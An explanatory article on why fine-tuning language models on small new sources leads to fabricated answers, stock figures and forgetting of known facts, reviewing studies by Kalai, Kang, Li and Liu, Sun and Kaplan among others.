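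A pre-trained model already has attention patterns that support recall, so fine-tuning is unlikely to produce the same long plateau. Zucchet and colleagues also found that models learned about new groups of people more easily as training went on. The order of learning is more likely to carry over to fine-tuning, since it depends mainly on how many examples share a form.

The researchers also tested their model on the names of 16,000 people who weren't in its training data. The sensible response would be to spread the probability over all the possible values, which gives the baseline loss. Instead, the loss on these people rose above the baseline soon after the plateau, just as the model was starting to learn facts about the people in its training data. A loss above the baseline means the model is favouring particular answers without any grounds. For example, if it puts 50% on one major out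 of 100 and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is 5.2 instead of 4.6.

The model was still less confident about these strangers than about people it had learned. Its top choice had a lower average probability, and its probabilities were more spread out. In principle, the probabilities therefore contain some information about whether the model has stored a fact, even though the sentences read the same either way. But a difference between group averages doesn't establish a reliable test for a single answer, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary. The training biographies also gave an attribute for every name, so the model had no examples of refusing to answer.

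The model already had this overconfidence when fine-tuning on new people began. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model learned the new facts only with longer training. Mixing in biographies of the original people, a method called replay, helped restore the old facts but didn't prevent the initial drop. The damage seems to come from new facts interfering with stored ones, which a later section covers.

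People who had appeared only rarely in the original training were much easier to teach. In a separate run with 128,000 people, further training on the 120,000 less frequent ones raised the model's accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a rapid collapse. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether a source is new to the model or already partly learned. It also suggests that a short run on new material can end after the model's recall of old facts has worsened but before it has learned the new ones. The step counts won't transfer to a model with billions of parameters and a different learning rate.

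### Training that rewards an answer without a basis

The usual explanation for why the model guesses instead of declining to answer is that it learned this behaviour in training. If the training data contain answers the model has no way of knowing, training rewards it for answering anyway.

Gao gave an early version of this argument in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. It concerns a model that learns to imitate a person who has information the model lacks. If x is what the person writes and h is the missing information, the model's best imitation follows

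P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling x from this distribution is the same as drawing h at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to it, and then writing x as if h were known. Suppose an archivist who always knows the answer writes the Ostrey training pairs. When the model hasn't learned an answer, it can best imitate the archivist by picking a plausible name and stating it with the same confidence.

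John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the idea widely known in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, Schulman compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that looks up answers in the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on a question about the genre teaches the model to give correct answers. But if the graph doesn't contain the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, training on the answer "Solo" teaches the model to guess. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has more knowledge than they do.

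Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) describes two possible results of fine-tuning on a question-answer pair when the answer is new to the model. The model may memorise the pair, which is harmless but teaches it nothing about other questions, or it may generalise from the pair and learn to make things up. A commenter replied that this argument fails if fine-tuning updates all the weights, because the model's knowledge then changes along with its behaviour.

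The commenter is right about the trained pair, since training on "Solo" makes "Solo" more likely. People who fine-tune on a small source often only want the model to memorise the pairs. But the objection doesn't cover questions outside the source. A model can learn who managed the Hull works and, from the same examples, learn to name a manager for a Leeds works that never existed.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a testable prediction. When a model can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best such "blind guess" ignores the question entirely:

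P_unf(y) = the distribution P(y) that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar training examples

Kang and colleagues predicted that, after ordinary fine-tuning, a model would respond to unfamiliar questions by falling back on the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

The first test of this idea used multiple-choice questions and two fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B. In the first copy's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second copy's set, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards half B and half C.

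They then used trivia questions, judging how unfamiliar each was by how many of 12 sampled answers the original model got wrong. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model whose unfamiliar training questions were labelled "I don't know" instead declined to answer more often as familiarity fell. A third model saw the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its refusals didn't depend on familiarity. The second model's behaviour was therefore due to which training questions had the label, not how many did.

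The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on answers it generates. One scheme gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong answer or a refusal. A random guess among four answer letters then scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for refusing, so the model learned to guess. When a refusal scored 0 instead, the model learned to refuse unfamiliar questions.

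These are good tests of how a model treats new questions similar to its training questions, but they don't cover a model that has memorised a tiny source through repetition. The blind guess would also look different in that case. The only personal names on the Ostrey page are Edith Marrack and Tobias Renn, so a model that falls back on the names in its training answers would put one of them in the wrong place instead of inventing a new name.

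Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested Schulman's prediction about small models more directly in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*. They had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B answer trivia questions, kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set of labels. Across five training lengths, the 13B model's labels led to 125% more wrong answers on average than the 7B model's own labels.

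The comparison has a flaw, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The larger model knew more, so its labels contained fewer refusals, and that alone might make the 7B model answer more readily. The counts fit this explanation fairly well. The 7B model trained on these labels answered about 1,570 more of the 17,524 test questions on average, and the net gain was split almost exactly evenly between right and wrong answers. If it had been inventing answers from nothing, far fewer than half of the extra ones should have been right. The labels seem to have made the model willing to answer when it had only an even chance of being correct.

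Evaluation can encourage guessing too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than a refusal. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is 9 points at t = 0.9. Training several versions of the Ostrey model and keeping the one with the most correct answers also rewards guessing, because if two versions know the same facts, the one that guesses has the advantage.

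### Facts that appear exactly once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how much a calibrated model should be expected to fabricate facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The limit holds even when nothing is wrong with the model's data.

The argument starts from an old statistical estimate. Suppose 20% of the items in a large random sample are facts that appear only once. If you remove an item at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining sample doesn't contain its fact. So about 20% of future items should be facts that the sample doesn't contain.

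Now consider a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies, which is what it means for a model to be calibrated. It has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to fabrications. In symbols, with 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / possible false statements) − 7/√n

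MF is the share of the n training documents whose fact appears exactly once. The result assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It applies to text the model generates without a prompt.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and refusals. In their version,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

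Here err is the rate of wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once, not counting refusals. |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random independently of the others, and test questions follow the same distribution as training questions.

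Suppose a model has 100 million training examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 0.5%, because a birthday has 364 wrong answers, and the third is 1.5%. A calibrated model must then answer at least 18% of birthday questions wrongly. This minimum can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate.

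The proof links producing answers to classifying them as true or false. A language model can serve as a classifier if we count every answer whose probability is above a cut-off as true. When facts follow no pattern, no classifier can do well on the ones it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate at which a model produces errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, apart from corrections like those above.

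Fabrication is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated in this sense. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because rescaling badly calibrated probabilities would lower the loss. The argument also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that models often invent article titles even though real titles tend to appear in many places, so there must be another explanation for this, such as limited capacity.

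### Why the bound doesn't predict the rate for a small source

A model trained on the Ostrey page need not get nearly everything wrong, even though the page states each of its facts once and so has a singleton rate close to 100%. The most obvious reason is the size of the sample. The table shows the largest lower limit the 2025 formula can give, assuming every fact appears once, the model is perfectly calibrated, and the number of wrong answers is huge.

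| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400% | None |
| 1,260 | 219% | None |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% | 88% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Below about 7,900 examples, the formula allows an error rate of zero whatever the data look like, partly because its constants are loose. The 2023 version subtracts only 40 percentage points for a sample of 300, so it could still give a calibrated model a minimum error rate of about 60% on facts with an enormous number of false alternatives.

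But after many epochs on a small source, the model isn't calibrated in the relevant sense. The argument for calibration depends on minimising the loss on the whole distribution of text, which training on fresh text at every step comes close to doing. Training on the same 300 pairs fifty times minimises the loss on those pairs and adds no independent samples. The model can correctly assign 99% probability to every trained answer while its probabilities for everything else are far off.

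Miscalibration lowers the limit but doesn't determine what the model will do. Suppose the source answers 40% of users' questions and the model has memorised all those answers. One version of the model confidently invents an answer to each remaining question, and another always declines. If the real data would have contained an answer to every question, both versions have the same miscalibration, δ = 0.6, but the first is wrong on 60% of the questions and the second on none. The formula doesn't capture this difference, which the behavioural account explains by what training taught each version to do without a stored answer.

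Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the closest experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first used very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate didn't reach 100% because miscalibration also rose.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. The training sets had 10,000 examples, and the share of biographies seen once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Less repetition again meant more fabrication. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the data. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse,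 and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to most people fine-tuning a model today, because GPT-2 shares its basic design with the Llama models.

Even these gains may not help much with closed-book questions. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote freely, where it could do better by writing more often about people it had learned well. When a user asks about the Hull works, the question fixes the subject. When the T5 model was asked about specific people, the late repetition left its accuracy roughly unchanged, while ordinary training continued to improve it slowly.

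## Why learned names and figures turn up in the wrong answers

When the Ostrey model names Edith Marrack as manager of the Hull works, it has learned the name but not where it belongs. A model trained on a small set of similar examples may make this kind of error repeatedly, giving the same few phrases and figures whatever the question, sometimes even when its prompt contains the correct information.

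### What a uniform dataset teaches

Suppose a source has 300 company summaries, and each ends with a sentence about operating cash flow. A model can lower its loss on all 300 by making that sentence likely at the end of any summary. Every training example includes the sentence, so none trains the model to leave it out. The amounts vary from company to company, so the model learns them less well than the words around them. Given a text with no cash flow figure, it may still begin the sentence and then need an amount to finish it.

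The form of training answers can spread to unrelated tasks too. In *InstructReplay* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three assistant models on 9,600 question-answer pairs with answers of about 30 tokens. The models' answers to general requests had previously averaged about 340 tokens. On a set of reasoning problems, a program couldn't extract a result from 45% of the answers, up from 6% before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed this to the models shifting towards short, direct answers on all tasks.

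Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of such a general shift inside models. They recorded models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token, on random web pages before and after fine-tuning on a narrow topic. The average difference reflected the training topic even though the pages were random. They then added a scaled copy of this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cake baking. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake baking method. The scaling exaggerates the effect, so this doesn't show that the model would bring up cakes on its own.

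They propose that when every training example shares a concept, it is easier for a model to represent that concept all the time. To test this, they restored the original activations along that one direction. This made all three models worse at predicting the training texts and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing unrelated web text into the training data mostly removed the shift, although one model then learned the new facts less well.

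### The same cash flow in every summary

Li and Liu's *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) gives the most striking example of stock figures. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a seven-billion-parameter assistant model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. Each example paired a text with an instruction, such as to summarise it or list its risk factors. Training lasted one epoch, or about 60 weight updates, and used LoRA with compressed weights. They trained a second version on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 arithmetic tasks.

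The test was to summarise 240 texts, each included in the prompt. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from annual reports filed by US companies. Half the texts contained absolute amounts, and the other half contained none, though some of those had percentages. A program checked each summary at three levels. The rates below are the shares of summaries with at least one flagged item.

| Level | What the program looks for | Original model | After report training | After report, concept and arithmetic training |
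|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | Invented amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | Invented amounts without a currency, such as "1011 million" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | Unsupported claims about a quantity, such as "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

In one of the real excerpts, the chip maker NVIDIA reported that its data centre revenue had grown by 142% in a year, but the excerpt gave no amounts of money. The original model repeated the 142%. The report-trained model wrote that revenue was USD 1.3 billion, growth was 13% and operating cash flow was USD 1038 million. The version with arithmetic training gave the same revenue, but put growth at 11% and cash flow at USD 1011 million.

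"USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the report-trained model's summaries and 2% of those from the version with arithmetic training. "USD 1011 million" appeared in none of the report-trained model's summaries and half of the other version's. The original model produced neither figure. Errors made with a text in the prompt usually reveal little about what fine-tuning stored, but these amounts weren't in the NVIDIA text, so the fine-tuned models must have produced them from their weights.

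The words "operating cash flow of USD" were even more common, at 97% and 80%, but they aren't always a sign of fabrication. The report-trained model produced 80 summaries of synthetic texts with amounts. All of them contained a phrase or value on Li and Liu's list of stock patterns, but the program found an invented currency amount in only 47. In the other 33, the model had presumably put a figure from the text into its standard sentence. A filter for the phrase alone would therefore reject some good summaries. Repeated values are a better warning sign, and Li and Liu suggest investigating any numerical pattern that appears in more than 10% of outputs regardless of the input.

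After fine-tuning, the model's lists of key points improved from 3.8 to 4.9 on a five-point automatic score, while its summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. There were only ten examples of each. A tester who looked only at key points would have thought the fine-tuning had gone well.

### Whether arithmetic training made it worse

Li and Liu conclude that arithmetic training increases fabrication. The breakdown of overt inventions by type of text gives this much weaker support than the overall rise from 82.5% to 90.8%:

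| Text to summarise | Original model | After report training | After report, concept and arithmetic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real, no amounts (40) | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| Real, with amounts (40) | 35% | 90% | 85% |

The whole increase comes from synthetic texts that contain amounts. The rate fell on the real excerpts, which are closer to what a user would supply.

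The second version also had more training examples than the first (3,500 compared with 1,000), so Li and Liu trained a third version on 3,500 examples of report writing only. Its rate of overt inventions was 64.6%, compared with 90.8% for the second version. Because these two versions had the same number of examples, Li and Liu attribute the 26-point gap to the type of data.

But in all 27 of the synthetic cases Li and Liu inspected, the third version repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. The repeated figures were mostly copied correctly from the text, and the repetition left little room for invented ones. Li and Liu accept that this makes 64.6% artificially low but say the 26-point gap is unaffected, which can't be right because 64.6% is one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. The arithmetic tasks and concept questions also came together, and no run separates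 their effects on the summaries.

The argument that poor arithmetic isn't the cause of the invented amounts is stronger, because summarising the NVIDIA excerpt requires no calculation. The model only has to leave out figures it hasn't been given. It can learn some arithmetic, since a version trained only on arithmetic got 32% of 50 calculations right to within 1%, while the original model got none right.

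### How far to trust the figures

Li and Liu's inspection attributes the original model's 35% rate on real texts with amounts to the program sometimes flagging amounts that the model had copied correctly. Two people also labelled outputs for 50 of the texts, and six of the program's seven false alarms about currency amounts involved the original model. Missed inventions were more common for amounts without a currency, where the program missed 34 of the 73 that both people had marked. The rates of 34.6% and 45.8% are therefore probably too low. The covert-implicit row is close to useless for comparing the models, because most of the original model's 17.9% seems to be faithful paraphrase.

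Source texts without amounts avoid most of these problems, because any currency amount in the summary must be invented. For these texts, the original model invented an amount in 1 of 120 summaries, and the report-trained model did so in 116. Matching errors could not plausibly explain that difference.

The paper also has some careless errors in its numbers. The abstract gives 98% for the version with arithmetic training, but the tables give 90.8%. The paper reports 5.4% for the original model, but 15 flagged summaries out of 240 is 6.3%. Some of these errors may be left over from an earlier draft, since the paper mentions "original findings" on a smaller set of texts. A more serious limitation is that the results come from one model, released in 2023, and fine-tuning may increase fabrication less in newer models.

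The content of the training summaries also matters, but the paper doesn't show any of them. If some contained amounts that were missing from their input texts, the training rewarded the model for inventing figures, as in the imitation argument from the previous section. If every amount came from the input, the result is more worrying, because even careful data would have produced the same fault. The code that generated the data is public, so someone could check. Anyone preparing a similar dataset can use a program to list every number in a training answer that doesn't appear in its input.

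Li and Liu call the fault "template injection" and describe the stock values as memorised, but they leave the origin of the values to future work. The model may instead have guessed them one digit at a time. The test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit and 1 is the most common first digit in the training amounts, it will start with 1 every time, then choose the most common second digit, and so on. It could therefore repeat the same number in summary after summary, even if that number is nowhere in the training data. Values such as 3.3 billion, 1.3 billion and 1033 million, with their many 1s and 3s, would fit this explanation. Searching the training file for "3.3 billion" would help show whether the value is a misplaced detail or a guess.

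### Stock answers to closed-book questions

Something similar happens without a text in the prompt. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on small sets of facts it didn't know, then asked it about 21,000 questions, ten times each with different example questions in the prompt. The original model gave 48,136 distinct answers, but after training on ten new facts for ten epochs, it gave 22,804. In the runs with ten new facts, the model answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times, about 4.5% of responses. It had also almost stopped declining to answer, which a later section discusses.

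Most of the stock answers weren't among the ten the model had trained on. In the run with only those ten, it gave a stock answer for 29% of the known facts it lost and a trained answer for only 4%. In runs with 500 new facts and some known ones mixed in, it gave a stock answer for 1% of the lost facts and an answer from one of the new facts for 22% to 23%. So training on ten new facts made the model repetitive, while training on 500 led it more often to give newly learned answers to the wrong questions. Training on a single new fact did neither, and the model still gave 48,084 distinct answers afterward. Some of the overlap between wrong answers and trained ones may be coincidence, since an answer such as "London" is correct for many questions and an easy wrong guess for others.

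### How one new word spreads

A model can learn a word from a single text and then use it in the wrong answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) used 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword had 110 texts, which ranged from true statements to scrambled words. In one text, the colour most associated with joy is vermilion.

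The researchers trained on one text at a time. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive updates, and the other seven came from ordinary instruction data or Wikipedia. After training on the text about joy, a PaLM 2 model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also gave vermilion as the colour of sand and of human skin.

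They measured this "priming" with the score

S_prime = the average, over test prompts, of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

If the probability of "vermilion" after a prompt about sand rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the score for that prompt is 100, even though the model will still rarely write the word. A high score can therefore come with few visible errors, though the researchers confirmed that the keywords also appeared more often in sampled text.

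The pattern was clear after only three exposures, with the text included in just one of every 20 batches. It spread mostly to prompts on the same theme, so "vermilion" turned up far more often in response to prompts about colours than to prompts about jobs or countries. The Ostrey model would therefore be more likely to give "Tobias Renn" in answers about other managers than in answers about towns.

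The best predictor of how much a keyword spread was the probability the model gave it in its text before training. Keywords spread when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and hardly spread when it was higher. The probability predicted spread better than the text's length, its readability or the model's overall loss on it, and the relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and the same starting probabilities on those prompts, yet the keyword still spread more from texts where it was less expected, so the relationship isn't just a product of dividing by small numbers.

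By this measure, a new source contains many risky words. A model is unlikely to predict "Tobias" after "managed by", while a plausible year such as 1934 may already have a probability of about 1%, so names might spread more readily than years. This is an extrapolation, because Sun and colleagues mostly trained on one text at a time. When they trained on two texts with different themes, each keyword spread about as much as it would have alone, but that doesn't show what happens with 60 personal names at once.

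The cause is still unclear. Perhaps a model must change more to learn text that contains an unexpected word, and the larger change also affects its answers to other questions. Spread and memorisation rose together during the first five updates in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

### Two ways to limit the spread

One remedy is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word. In one of the study's original sentences, a ripe banana's main colour is vermilion. The rewrite first describes the banana as bright red-orange, then gives "vermilion" as the more accurate term, which makes the word much easier to predict. Sun and colleagues tried this "stepping-stone" method on the 48 texts whose keywords had spread most. Median spread fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Choosing the most extreme cases may make any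 remedy look slightly more effective than it is, but ordinary rewording of the texts reduced the spread less.

The method seems less suited to names and figures than to unusual terms that have a meaning, such as a product category or a technical process. "Red-orange" helps a model predict "vermilion", but no description on the Ostrey page helps it predict "Tobias Renn". A rewrite could say that the Hull works had its own manager before naming him. That would make it easier to predict that a name comes next, but would help little in predicting which name.

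The other remedy changes the weights after training. The researchers compared each weight with its value 20 updates earlier, undid the largest 8% of the changes and kept the rest. The median score fell by 96% in PaLM 2, by about 70% in Gemma and by about 50% in Llama, while memorisation stayed largely intact. PaLM 2's ability to predict Wikipedia text didn't suffer either. Undoing only 4% of the changes had a mild effect.

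The largest changes matter surprisingly little for remembering the text, and Sun and colleagues don't have an explanation. They found the method by accident, after seeing that a model that kept only the largest 15% of the changes both remembered the text and spread the keyword. With hundreds of facts in the source, the model might need the largest changes to recall some facts, so anyone who tries this should run the source questions again afterwards.

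## Why learning new facts damages facts already known

After training on the Ostrey page, a model may no longer name Torricelli as the inventor of the mercury barometer, even though the page never mentions him. Most research on this kind of loss builds on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

### The original experiment

Researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions about real people, places and works, and varied the share of questions whose answers the model didn't know. They tested it on 10,481 other questions about the same 12 kinds of fact, which it had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training. The model didn't know the answers to about a third of the test questions, which limited its accuracy to roughly 67%.

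The model was trained for 50 epochs, by which time it could reproduce every training answer. Accuracy on questions outside the training data peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, which take longer to learn. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the remaining examples.

More unknown examples also meant fewer known ones, which could have lowered accuracy on its own. To check this, the researchers removed the unknown examples and trained on only the known ones. Removing them made almost no difference to peak accuracy. But after 50 epochs, models trained on the full mix did worse than those trained only on its known part, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. This suggests that the new facts themselves lowered accuracy, but mostly after the model had learned them.

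A straight line described the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training data that is known and fitted by the model, and U is the share that is unknown and fitted. If half the training data are unknown, and the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, then K = 0.45 and U = 0.05, and the line predicts 39.8% accuracy. Once the model has fitted everything, K and U are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. For this mix, Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The line is two to three points too low both times, but its predicted fall of 3.4 points is close to the actual 4.2.

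These averages hide much larger losses, because they include many facts the model barely knew or didn't know at all. The researchers also trained separate models on one category of facts each and tested them on HighlyKnown facts, which the original model had answered correctly every time:

| Facts in the training data | HighlyKnown test facts correct at the peak | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
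| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The WeaklyKnown row matters for anyone checking a source before training, because training on facts can do considerable damage even if the model occasionally answers questions about them correctly.

The damage also spread to seven kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, training on where places are could affect answers about who founded a company. Accuracy on these questions fell by at most about 6 points, compared with 14 for the kinds of question in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

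### The same loss in newer models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They measured the damage only on held-out HighlyKnown facts.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 93% of these questions correctly after the first epoch or two, when it had learned the format of the task. Its accuracy fell to 78% as it learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left the new facts out, the model finished at 96%. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished at 85% to 86% with the new facts and 95% to 97% without them.

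Testing only HighlyKnown facts understates the damage. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone, however, cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to 5%, while training on the mix left it at about 14%. So leaving unknown facts out of training protects the facts a model knows well, but not necessarily those it barely knows.

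Accuracy fell much less with ordinary instruction data. During training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset, accuracy on held-out known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over three epochs, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. The test had only 229 questions, so the net drop was about six answers. A source like the Ostrey page is closer to the controlled experiment, because nearly everything in it is new to the model.

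### Names that resemble real ones

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question and the possible answers were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts in every run.

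Training on name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on held-out known facts by several points even in the smaller runs, and by 39 points when there were a million of them. Training on the random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, even with a million of them.

A second test replaced one or two pieces of each name-like word with random ones. Before training, the researchers measured how close the model's internal vectors for these words were to its vectors for real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

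| Place names | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 pp |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 pp |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 pp |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 pp |

The answers mattered much less than the names. In a test with a million facts, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels. Training on name-like places still lowered scores by 38 to 41 points, and training on identifiers still lowered them by about 4.

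### A simple model of the interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results with an associative memory, a simplified model in which a single matrix stores all the facts. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. If f(x) is the stored answer for x, the matrix is

W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

To answer a question about x, the model gives every possible answer a score and chooses the highest:

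s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

Now suppose training adds a new fact, that subject j has answer a. The loss is −log p_a, where p_y is the probability the model gives to answer y. Its derivative with respect to the score of y is p_y − 1 if y is the right answer and p_y if it isn't. A training step moves the scores in the opposite direction, raising the right answer and lowering the rest. With learning rate η, the matrix changes by

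ΔW = η (u_a − ū) kⱼᵀ

where ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

The matrix is shared, so this step also changes the scores for an old subject h. Substituting ΔW into the scoring formula gives the change in the score of any answer y:

u_yᵀ ΔW kₕ = η × u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) × kⱼᵀkₕ

The last factor, kⱼᵀkₕ, is the overlap between the new key and the old one. For keys of length 1, it is their cosine similarity. If the overlap is 0, the update doesn't affect the old fact. If it is large, then when the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, much of the increase in Greece's score also applies to Milan.

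The model gets Milan wrong once another country's score overtakes Italy's. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 0.5 and Italy's score stays fixed, while ten updates each raise Greece's score on the new facts by 0.1, for a total of 1.0. With an overlap of 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7 and overtakes Italy's, but with an overlap of 0.05 it rises by only 0.05 and Italy stays well ahead.

In a real dataset, other invented places are in Peru or Japan, so the pushes partly cancel out. What remains grows more slowly than the number of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

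Pr(forget h) ≈ g(m / (η √(S/d)))

Here m is the right answer's lead before training, d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a decreasing function. S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact. Forgetting should therefore rise with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old fact and the learning rate. A larger lead makes forgetting less likely, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts were damaged more than HighlyKnown ones.

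This account predicts the order of the results in the table above, but not their size. The identifiers' measured similarity to real cities was 0.45, far above the 0.05 in the example. At that similarity, a million identifiers would make S at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, S can't exceed 10,000 even if every overlap is 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places.

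Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative and use the similarities only to rank the four kinds of name. The mismatch may arise because all the model's vectors share a large common component, which would inflate the measured similarities without causing interference. The derivation also treats the keys as fixed, but the researchers found that the internal vectors of held-out places moved during training, about twice as far with name-like places as with identifiers.

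### When every fact of one kind is new

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of fact are damaged when a model learns new ones. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B extra pre-training on 2,000 of these people, so that it knew the facts about them, and left out the other 1,000. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the four kinds of fact. In each run, the questions about one kind covered only new people, and the questions about the other three covered only known people.

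| Kind of fact that was all new in training | Known facts of that kind correct when all training facts were known | When that kind was all new |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three kinds fell by at most 3.2 points, probably because the model was still training on known examples of them. Accuracy on a separate set of real-world questions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

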